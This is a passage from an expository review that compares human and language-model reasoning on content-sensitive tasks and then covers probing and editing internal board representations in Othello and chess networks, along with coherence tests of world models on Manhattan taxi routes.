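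Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each. His examples come mostly from image recognition. One network confidently labelled a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls a crossword puzzle, but it had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

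Some differences survive this treatment. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial. All nine performed at or near chance. Both sides had the same two possible answers, and adding human limitations to the networks could hardly have helped them, so Firestone concludes that this difference was deep. (These were image networks from before 2020, not language models.)

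A fair comparison on written tasks mainly requires matching instructions, practice, time and tools. A participant in an experiment usually reads instructions, tries an example and thinks for a while before answering. A language model that has to answer immediately gets much less preparation. Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, criticised unequal test conditions in 2023. Wu and colleagues cite him when they acknowledge that their own test may not have given the models a sufficient "execution budget". They reply that adding worked examples could count as increasing this budget, and that a sizeable gap remained even with the examples. However, worked examples mainly provide practice. They do not give the models time to go back and correct their work, which people have in Wu and colleagues' hypothesis.

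### The same logic with cards and with drinks

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known test of whether people reason independently of content. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Participants must decide which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

The answer is D and 7, because only a card with a D on one side and something other than a 3 on the other can break the rule. Turning over the 3 is pointless, since the rule permits any letter on its other side. Most of Wason's participants chose D, but they were much more likely to choose 3 than 7.

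In another version of the task, the cards stand for people in a bar, and the rule is that anyone who drinks alcohol must be at least 21. The cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logical structure is the same. The change is in surface form, much like the renaming in Mystery Blocksworld.

Education only partly removes the problem. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which even mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved the abstract version less than half the time. These people must have known the logic, so their mistakes illustrate how people can fail at a task despite having the competence for it.

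Lampinen and colleagues gave their own version, with new problems, to both people and language models. Each had to choose exactly two cards, so random guessing would be right one time in six. Overall, people did not do significantly better than chance, even after the researchers offered a bonus for good performance. The models were generally more accurate. Both groups did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, though the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

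People who took longer did better, which partly fits Wu and colleagues' hypothesis. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance on the realistic rules but remained near chance on the arbitrary ones. The experiment may have been too small to detect an improvement on the arbitrary rules. Participants also chose how long to spend, so the slower ones may have done better because they were more careful or motivated. Still, these results give little support to the idea that a minute or two of extra thought makes people's reasoning independent of content.

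### Believable conclusions and shared mistakes

Lampinen and colleagues also tested syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In the syllogism "All dogs are animals, and some animals are brown, so some dogs are brown," the conclusion is true but does not follow, because the brown animals might all be horses. Replacing "brown" with "cats" keeps the same form but gives the absurd conclusion that some dogs are cats, which makes the mistake obvious. In an earlier study they cite, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

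In the new experiment, people and most of the models (Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5) showed the same bias. All of them were more accurate when a conclusion's believability matched its validity. But on a much easier task, such as deciding what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both people and models were highly accurate and content had no significant effect.

Models resembled people on individual problems as well as in average scores. Syllogisms that people found hard tended to be hard for the models, and the models were less confident about problems that people answered slowly. Larger models were more accurate overall but not necessarily less affected by content. Adding worked examples improved accuracy slightly but did not remove the effect of content.

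People and the models also made different mistakes. On the card problem, people often chose D and 3, the two cards that the rule mentions. The models did this less often, but they chose cards like F, to which the rule does not apply, more often than people did. Some of these patterns depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers, so the difference may not be strong evidence of how the models reason.

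Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the shared biases, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. The models may have copied human mistakes from their training text, or people and models may both have learned to favour believable conclusions because most of what they encounter is believable. The first explanation would make the resemblance much less informative, because a model could reproduce a human mistake without making it for the same reason people do.

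Either way, the human results are a problem for the first step of the argument from failures to missing world models, because people's accuracy changes with the content even though they presumably have good models of both cards and bars. Defenders of the argument can reply that people don't seem to consult a general model of the situation when they choose the 3, but the same reply can be made for language models. A drop in accuracy shows that a system did not rely on a general procedure in that test, but not whether it has one that it could use under other conditions.

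### Plans without the usual objects

If content affects both people and models, the remaining evidence for a difference between them has to come from how much each one's performance drops. *Structured, flexible, and robust* (Collins, Wong and colleagues, 2022) compared 240 people with GPT-3. The tasks were to plan how to reach one of 28 goals, such as getting a sofa onto a roof, or to explain why one of 28 events did not have its usual consequence.

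The researchers made the tasks less familiar by banning words:

1. One group of participants answered freely.
2. The researchers collected all the concrete nouns in those answers.
3. A new group answered the same questions without the most common noun.
4. Another group had to avoid every noun on the list.

If most people planned to wash the dishes with a sponge, the next group would have to do it without one, and the last group might also have to do it without soap or a sink. The goal stays the same, but the restrictions rule out the usual answer. For a language model, they also make the acceptable answers less probable as text.

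GPT-3 answered the same questions. Then 393 people rated the answers from 1 to 7 without knowing who or what had written them. The human answers got higher ratings in every condition, and the advantage grew with each restriction. People's explanations also got clearly worse under the restrictions, and their plans got slightly worse. GPT-3's mistakes often involved basic physical facts. For example, it wrote that blue dye did not show up on a carpet because the carpet was white.

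Some features of the experiment favoured GPT-3. Its prompt contained 12 or 15 worked examples, and the researchers discarded its worst-written answers before the final rating. Other features favoured people, who could think before they wrote and earned a bonus for quality, while GPT-3 had to write its answer straight away, without a draft. The study is good evidence that GPT-3 was less flexible than people when it wrote answers directly, but it can't show whether a model that first works out a plan would have the same weakness.

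Collins and colleagues also tested a language model combined with a conventional planner in a simpler block-stacking world. The model translated each goal into a formal program, and the planner searched for a solution. This combination solved far more problems than a language model alone, which solved none in the most restricted condition.

### The dispute over altered alphabets

The most detailed dispute about fair conditions concerns letter-string analogies. A typical problem asks what "i j k l" should become if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e". Most people answer "i j k m", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these problems. They concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

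GPT-3 might simply have known the alphabet well. To test this, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave people and models the same kinds of problems with altered alphabets. In one alphabet, *b* and *u* swap places, so the letter after *t* is *b*. If "q r s" becomes "q r t", then "r s t" should become "r s b" instead of "r s u". They changed the positions of up to 20 letters, and in some problems replaced the letters with other symbols.

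Researchers tested 263 people online and three models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On simple problems, people remained highly accurate with altered alphabets, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. On more complex problems, such as those that also reversed the order of the letters, both people and models did badly even with the normal alphabet.

Every prompt included the reordered alphabet, and the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one. So they had mostly understood the new order, as GPT-4 had understood base 9, but made mistakes when they had to use it in a larger problem.

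However, the people and the models worked under different conditions. People completed a practice problem and saw its solution before they began, and they had roughly two minutes per problem. The models got no solved practice problem and no chance to write out their reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell chose this set-up because Webb and his colleagues' original claim was about models answering without examples. The set-up is therefore a fair test of that claim, but a less fair comparison with people.

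The comparison also depends on which people are tested. On the simplest problems with the normal alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better than the undergraduates in the original study. The same model score could therefore be above one human average and below another. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that rigorous comparisons are needed to support accurate claims about algorithms.

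### Is it a problem with counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the altered alphabets test counting as well as analogy. To find a letter's successor in an unfamiliar order, a solver must locate the letter in the list. Language models of that period were known to count badly, so they might have understood the analogy and still picked the wrong letter.

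To test this, Webb and colleagues used a fully shuffled alphabet that began "x y l k w b f z t". The relevant letters were next to each other in this order in some problems and two places apart in others. For example, if "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", then "k w b f" becomes "k w b t", because *m* comes two places after *v* and *t* two places after *f*.

The researchers gave six problems each to 99 people in the one-place condition and 97 others in the two-place condition. People did significantly better than GPT-4 when the model had to answer directly. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did about as well as people. Without being told to, it used code to look up the letters' positions and then worked out the pattern from the numbers. The published error counts imply that this version solved 40 of 60 one-place problems and 30 of 60 two-place problems.

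GPT-4's mistakes with code also resembled human ones in that many followed a valid rule other than the intended one. For example, "a d c b e" becomes "a b c d e" if you sort the letters, which is the intended rule, but also if you swap the second and fourth letters. For "k h i j g", sorting gives "g h i j k", while swapping gives "k j i h g", which counts as wrong. Of the 50 mistakes by GPT-4 with code, 23 (46%) were of this kind. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives the corresponding share for Lewis and Mitchell's human participants as 38.59%.

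The experiment does not isolate counting, though. GPT-4 without code was prompted to give only the answer, while the version with code was free to write a long chain of thought, and usually did. Its improvement could have come from the code, the written reasoning or both. The counting explanation is favoured by the results on problems that required extending a sequence by a letter two places along. GPT-4 with code got nine out of ten of these wrong, each time taking the interval to be one place without using code to find it. It used code on the tenth and got it right.

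Webb and colleagues also tried a new shuffled alphabet, in case GPT-4 had seen the original problems in training. The version with code performed almost identically. This makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation and supports their view that GPT-4 could find the analogy once it could handle the list.

But counting can't explain all of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They also used digit matrices, which are grids of numbers where the solver uses a pattern to fill in a blank. Moving the blank from the bottom right corner sharply reduced the models' accuracy but did not affect people's. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either. In a separate test with short stories, changing the order of the possible answers affected the models' choices but not people's. None of these tasks requires finding a letter in an unfamiliar alphabet. The results suggest that the models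 depended on features of the usual presentation that people could ignore.

### A teapot for drawing circles

Analogy problems are artificial, so a model might do better when it can use ordinary knowledge about objects. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, tested this by asking which object could replace a missing tool. In one problem, the task was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but the teapot works because its round bottom can be traced.

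As a control, participants were also asked which object goes best with the usual tool, and the correct answer was the ruler. The models answered each question six times, once for each order of the three options.

| | Finding the associated object | Choosing the tool that works |
|---|---|---|
| 30 adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| 42 children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.1% | 58.9% |
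| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| GPT-3 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

GPT-3's score for unusual tools is far below the 33% expected from guessing, so it was favoring the wrong objects. Yiu and colleagues think the models were following associations between words. They regard language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people already know. In their view, discovering a new use for a teapot requires an understanding of causes that large amounts of text may not provide.

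The comparison with adults is convincing because adults beat GPT-4 by about 20 points and the models received the same text as the human participants. The comparison with children is weaker. The children also saw animations of each problem, which may have made the useful shapes easier to notice, although Yiu and colleagues report that, in ongoing work, children succeed with text alone. The nine-point difference between GPT-4 and the children is also less than two standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it.

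The models' scores also varied widely, which makes it hard to conclude that learning from text sets a low limit on performance. GPT-3 chose the right tool 9% of the time and GPT-4 76% of the time, although both had learned mainly by predicting text. The children may still have learned about objects very differently, from far less language and by handling them. But GPT-4 nearly matched the children in 2023, so this test is poor evidence of a lasting difference in ability.

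### Newer models and the remaining differences

Few studies directly compare people and newer models on these tasks. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a study by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on one kind of analogy, while GPT-4 and a large Llama model did worse. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the altered-alphabet test on Llama 3.1 70B, whose accuracy also fell as the alphabet differed more from the normal one. None of these is a reasoning model, and we found no study that repeats the human comparisons with a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026.

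Such a repetition would probably give different results, because reasoning models have become much better at rare ciphers and unfamiliar games. A model that can write out its steps should easily find the next letter in a printed alphabet. It is harder to guess whether these models still prefer believable conclusions or are misled by the order of the options.

Adults clearly beat GPT-4 at choosing tools when given the same text, and of the differences between people and the models of 2022 and 2023, this one holds up best when test conditions are matched more closely. The models' sensitivity to irrelevant details, such as the position of a blank or the order of the answers, also looks like a real difference, but only when the models answer directly, without written reasoning. The altered-alphabet gap largely closed once GPT-4 could reason in writing and use code. Dependence on content in general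 does not distinguish models from people, because people's performance depends on content too. An argument that language models lack the world models people have therefore needs evidence about what the models represent internally and whether they use it consistently, in addition to a drop in accuracy on unfamiliar content.

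## Board positions decoded from inside game-playing networks

Board games make it easier to study what a network represents internally. A short program can compute the exact position after any list of moves, and researchers can compare that position with the network's activations. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training language models on chess for this reason, but tested them only with prompts. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked for the board position in the activations of a network that played Othello.

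### Training on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns each square. For example, if Black opens at C5 and White replies at C6, the disc on D5 turns black and then white again, although D5 isn't in the list of moves.

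Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a network with eight layers and about 25 million parameters, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary was 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They gave it neither a board nor the rules, and nothing in its input indicated that C5 is next to C6.

One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. (The two sets of games differ in both size and style, so these figures can't show which of the two mattered.)

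To test whether the network had memorised whole games, the researchers trained it on 20 million games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, which rules out memorised games as the explanation. The result is weaker evidence about how the network handles unfamiliar boards, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

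### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which add up the activations with fixed weights, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Slightly more complex probes, with an extra layer of processing, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer of the network. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so most of the information about the board came from what the network had learned.

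To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers edited it:

1. They gave the network part of a game and paused its calculation after the fourth layer.
2. They adjusted the activations until the probe reported that one disc had changed colour.
3. They let the calculation continue and repeated the adjustment after each later layer, because the network tended to restore the original board.
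4. They compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

For example, after Black opens at C5, White can play C4, C6 or E6. If the researchers change D5 from black to white in the activations, the network should stop predicting C6 and start predicting B5, D3 and F5. No real game could produce this board, because Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white.

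Li and colleagues counted an error whenever the network predicted an illegal move or missed a legal one. The network averaged 0.12 errors on 1,000 edited boards that legal play could reach, and 0.06 on 1,000 that legal play could not reach. Without the edits, its predictions would have averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors. The network can't have learned the right moves for the unreachable boards from any game, so it must have derived them at least partly from the edited board.

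### Coding squares as "mine" and "yours"

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the more complex probes, which do some processing of their own, might compute the board themselves from simpler information in the activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by using linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours", instead of "black" or "white". The best accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

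A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. If *c* is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

$$c = m \times t$$

No weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals their product, *c*. So if the network stores *m*, a linear probe can read *m* directly but can't recover *c*. Storing *m* also makes sense because the rules of Othello are the same for both players.

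Linear probes made editing simpler too. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the activations at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha p_d$$

where *x* is the original activations, $p_d$ the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α the strength of the edit. This left 0.10 errors per board when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one, compared with about 2.7 without the edit.

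The result extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

### Chess and the skill of the players

Early attempts to edit the board inside an Othello network trained on human games worked poorly, which raised the possibility that only random games lead to a usable model of the board. Adam Karvonen suspected that the set of human games was too small. For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), he trained networks on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times the number of human Othello games. The larger network had 50 million parameters and made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games it played, every game had departed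 from the training data by the tenth turn.

A linear probe identified which of 13 possibilities was on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen then chose pieces that the network was about to move and erased them from its activations, without changing the written record of the game. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on the board without the piece from about 41% to 92%. Before the edit, most of the illegal moves used the missing piece. The edits were imperfect, though, and erasing one pawn also lowered the probe's confidence about other pawns.

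The network had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps to predict their moves. This estimate affected its play in unfamiliar positions. When games started with 20 random moves, its win rate against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a strong chess program, fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Karvonen suggests that the network took the random moves as a sign of weak players and so predicted weak moves. When he added a vector for high skill to its activations, the win rate rose to 43.2%.

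The added vector contained no information about the position, yet it recovered about half of the loss. The network was clearly performing below its competence on unfamiliar material. The rest of the loss may reflect real difficulty with strange positions, or it may occur because random moves can leave a player in a losing position.

### A readable board may go unused

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the Othello result with a crow outside a window. The crow can hear the players call out their moves but can't see the board. After many games, it starts calling out legal moves itself. Someone then finds two kinds of seeds on the ground, arranged to match the current position.

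The arrangement of seeds, like a successful probe, shows that the crow has the information, but the crow might still choose its calls without using it. Someone could test this by moving a seed and listening for a different call. The editing experiments do the equivalent with the network, and they provide much stronger evidence than probes alone that it uses the information.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) found signs that chess networks encode information about the board that they do not use to predict moves. They trained 24 networks and used a probe to read the board from the last layer of each. For each position, they calculated which small change to the activations would most affect the probe's reading and which would most affect the predicted move. These two directions were almost perpendicular in every network, so a change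 along one had little effect on the output tied to the other.

They also tried to cause illegal moves by steering games into positions where the probe was least accurate. The networks trained on the most games did make some illegal moves. For 81% to 98% of these moves, depending on the network, the board that the probe read from inside the network showed that the move was illegal.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards they extracted played no causal role in most of their networks. This may not contradict Karvonen's result, because his probe was most accurate at layer 12 of 16, and a network could use the board in its middle layers and keep only an unused trace of it in the last one. Balogh and Jelasity's evidence also comes mainly from these comparisons rather than from editing the board inside the network and observing the next move. Their results are a good reason to distrust a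 probe of the last layer, but weaker evidence about earlier layers.

### One general rule or many local ones

Editing shows that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, but not how it computes one. The network has to work out the current position from the whole list of moves in a few steps. Nanda and colleagues point out that it can't directly apply a single disc-flipping rule after every move, as a conventional program would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

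A 2024 analysis of Othello-GPT concluded that it probably works out the board position with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues describe one of these rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a particular neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning held by the player who just moved. This is right when the new disc has trapped the discs beside it, but it can be wrong when A4 was legal because of some other line, and later layers then have to correct it. The neuron doesn't apply the same rule elsewhere on the board.

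Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by trying to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. They then switched off the neurons associated with one pattern that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with only 8% where a different pattern did. So these neurons do what their rules describe, but the network often has other ways to identify a legal move.

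A network that uses many local rules still has a readable board that affects its output, so it should differ from a network that applies one general rule mainly on unusual positions. The network with one general rule should be as accurate on strange boards as on ordinary ones. The network with local rules should do well on a new board made up of familiar lines of discs, but make mistakes when its rules conflict or when a line was rare in its training data.

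Success on unreachable boards seems to favour a general rule but doesn't settle the question, because each edit changed only one disc and left most lines on the board familiar. Local rules can also be enough to identify every legal move in Othello. Only about a thousand patterns of trapped discs can make a move legal, a much shorter list than most real situations would require, and a network could in principle learn to recognise every one.

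Late in the game, the network seems to use shortcuts as well as its internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, it often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board. It can do this because most empty squares become legal moves as the board fills up. But editing the internal representation still changed the network's predictions at this stage, which had 0.11 errors on average with the edits and 1.99 without them.

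Othello-GPT's play also becomes less reliable as the game goes on. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% at move 58. The earlier figure of 0.01% counts only its top choice. Networks trained on games by good players have more trouble with unusual moves, as Vafa and colleagues found in Othello and Balogh and Jelasity in chess. These results fit a mixture of local rules and shortcuts better than one exact procedure.

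### Marcus's argument from chess

Marcus calls the Othello result the only solid one of its kind he has seen. In 2025 he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had been able to derive world models systematically from networks in more complicated settings. His case against language models relies largely on chess:

1. Chess programs, from Alan Turing's design in the 1940s to Stockfish, keep an explicit record of the board and update it after every move.
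2. Language models have no such record. They can imitate common openings because their training text contains so many examples.
3. By the middle of a game, there are too many possible positions to memorise, and the models start to make illegal moves. In tests by the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, o3 could be led into one after as few as four moves.
4. The training text contains the rules and a huge number of games, so the models had all the information they needed and still failed to form a proper model of the board.

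Karvonen's chess network, from a year earlier, is good evidence against the claim about more complicated games. The board position could be decoded from inside the network, which used it to choose moves and almost always played legally. Training on next-word prediction can therefore produce an internal model of a chessboard.

Marcus also objects that nobody can point to the place in a language model where it stores a particular fact. Researchers can do something close to this in Othello-GPT, where they can identify a direction in the activations for each square and change the predicted moves by changing the activations in that direction. These directions are still a model even though no programmer designed or labelled them. Occasional illegal moves are weak evidence that a network lacks a board representation, since Balogh and Jelasity's networks made such moves while an accurate board could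 still be decoded.

Marcus has a stronger case when he asks for a model that persists. Othello-GPT recomputes the position at each move, using partial results from earlier moves, rather than updating a single stored board. This makes little difference to its play if the list of moves is complete and the calculation is accurate. But an error-prone calculation may become harder as the list grows, while a program that stores the board has the same small update to make at every move.

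### From game networks to general language models

Generalising from these networks to the chatbots that Marcus criticises is a large step. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took a version of it in 2023, when he wrote that the Othello work supported the conclusion that "LLMs build world models". *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses Ng's claim. It accepts that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board and used it for prediction, but limits that conclusion to Othello.

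Othello-GPT was trained only on games, whereas a general language model learns chess from a small part of its training text, mixed with commentary and unrelated subjects. The general model may reduce its prediction errors more by learning other things than by tracking a chessboard exactly. Yuan and Søgaard's experiment is closer to this case because it used the same kinds of model that people use for language, but they trained those models on Othello first. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether a general model tracks a board without such training.

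Tests of chess play from 2025 had mixed results. *ChessArena* (2025) gave most models a list of legal moves because they could not play effectively without one. But o3, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one other model played competently in "blindfold" games, where a player must track the position from the moves alone. This would be hard to explain if these models had no usable representation of the board. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), reasoning models did much better than others, but the best model reached a rating of only 758, about the level of an average online player.

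Newer models play better. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported in February 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings on Kaggle's Game Arena, which include chess. A public leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, gives estimates for several recent models and for Maia-1900, a program trained to imitate human players:

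| Player | Estimated rating | Games | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (high reasoning) | 1963 | 51 | 99.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high reasoning) | 1867 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (medium reasoning) | 1864 | 14 | 99.2% |
| Maia-1900 | 1816 | 262 | 100.0% |

The ratings use a different scale from *LLM CHESS* and are uncertain because the language models have played few games. Still, these models clearly do more than recite openings. They make illegal moves at a low rate, but an experienced human player would almost never make one, and even a low rate matters over a whole game. If each move has a 99.2% chance of being legal and errors are independent, a player gets through 40 moves without an illegal one only about 73% of the time.

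Written reasoning seems to account for much of the improvement. In December 2025, chessbenchllm recorded games in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1, all with reasoning turned off, forfeited within 14 moves for illegal moves. *ChessArena* also found that models played much worse when they could not write out their reasoning. A reasoning model can write down where the pieces are and check a move against that description, as GPT-6 Astra did with its notes on unfamiliar games. Its legal moves may therefore depend on the written description. Only probes and edits of its activations could show how much of the position it also represents internally.

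## Testing whether a model tracks one consistent world

Probes and edits show what a network represents internally, while Vafa and colleagues test whether its outputs are coherent. A network that allows a left turn after one route to a street corner but not after another route to the same corner is not tracking one consistent city, even if most of its directions are right. These tests don't need access to the network's activations, but researchers have to know the world's exact rules.

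### Describing a world exactly

The tests apply to worlds that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. This is an abstract machine with a finite number of states, in which each move from a given state leads to exactly one next state. It has five parts:

- $Q$ is the set of states. For a taxi ride, a state is the current intersection together with the destination.
- $\Sigma$ is the set of possible moves, such as "north" or "end of ride".
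- $\delta$ is the rule that gives the next state, $\delta(q, a)$, after move *a* in state *q*.
- $q_0$ is the starting state.
- $F$ is the set of acceptable states. Here it contains every state except a dead end to which all illegal moves lead.

Let $L^W(q)$ be the set of all sequences of moves that the world *W* allows from state *q*, and $L^m(s)$ the set that the model *m* can produce after reading the sequence *s*. The model recovers the world, meaning that it can produce exactly the legal sequences, if

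$$L^m(s) = L^W(q)$$

for every acceptable state *q* and every sequence *s* that leads to it. Language models give almost any continuation a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues say that a model accepts a move only if its probability is above a threshold ε, usually 0.01.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proves that a model recovers the world if, after every sequence, it accepts all the legal next moves and no others. Earlier researchers used a simpler test for Othello and chess, counting how often the model's top choice was legal. A model can do almost perfectly on that test without representing anything about the world, even though the proof seems to justify the test.

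### A game where ignoring the board works

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Suppose the board has seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players take turns dropping discs into the columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column.

Now take a model that ignores the game and gives all seven columns the same probability every time. A column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, so it is full in one of 1,001 cases. The share of states with no full column, where every choice is legal, is

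$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

The model therefore gives a legal move in over 99% of states.

A test has to check more than one move ahead to expose this model. Suppose one board has 996 discs in the first column, another has 998, and all other columns are empty. Any next move is legal on both boards. But only the first board has room for three more discs in the first column, so the sequence 1, 1, 1 is legal only on that board. The same is true of the sequence 1, 5, 1, 2, 1.

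The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, guarantees that if an automaton has no redundant states, every pair of its states has a sequence that distinguishes them. The Myhill–Nerode boundary between states $q_1$ and $q_2$ contains the sequences that $q_1$ allows and $q_2$ does not, each cut off at the first move that $q_2$ forbids. The interior contains the sequences that both allow. In the example, the sequence 1, 1, 1 is on the boundary and 2, 2, 2 is in the interior. For one pair of boards that Vafa and colleagues describe, the interior contains about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves.

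### Measuring distinction and compression

Let $B_W$ be the true boundary between two states and $B_m$ the boundary that the model's behaviour implies after two sequences, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that lead to those states. Two scores compare them:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_W \cap (L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B_W|}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap (L^W(q_1) \setminus L^W(q_2))|}{|B_m|}$$

The backslash means "everything in the first set that is not in the second". Recall is the share of the real differences between the states that also appear in the model's behaviour. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's behaviour that are real.

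The distinction measure uses pairs of different states and reports precision and recall. The Connect-4 model accepts every move on every board, so it never distinguishes one state from another and its recall is zero.

The compression measure uses two different sequences that lead to the same state. There are no real differences to find, so the numerator of the precision formula is always zero. A pair therefore scores 0 if the model treats the two sequences differently, and Vafa and colleagues set the score to 1 if it does not. The average over many pairs is roughly the share that the model treats as equivalent. The Connect-4 model would score perfectly because it treats all sequences alike, so a model has to do well on both measures.

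Checking every possible continuation would take far too long, so in the taxi experiment the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations after one route and checked whether every move in them also passed the threshold after the other. One mismatch was enough to fail the pair. More samples could only have revealed more mismatches, so the reported compression scores are, if anything, too high.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

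The street map in the experiment has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets connecting them. Each training example gave an origin and a destination and then listed the turns between them as compass directions. Vafa and colleagues trained networks from scratch on three kinds of route:

- Shortest paths: 2.9 million shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides.
- Noisy shortest paths: 31 million routes, each the shortest under one of 50 simulated traffic patterns.
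- Random walks: 91 million routes that took random turns and ended at the stated destination.

The networks planned routes well between new pairs of origins and destinations. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from the last layer. The coherence scores were much less impressive:

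| Training routes | Next move legal | Intersection read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures in the first column are rounded, and no network was perfect. The random-walk network almost always told different states apart, but half the time it treated two routes to the same state differently. It scored 100% on compression when the researchers compared only the next move after each pair of routes, so its inconsistencies appeared only in later moves.

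### Detours

To see whether incoherence matters in practice, Vafa and colleagues interfered with the networks' routes. At each step, they replaced the network's move, with a set probability, by a random legal turn. They made sure that the taxi could still reach its destination. These are the shares of routes that were valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
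| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
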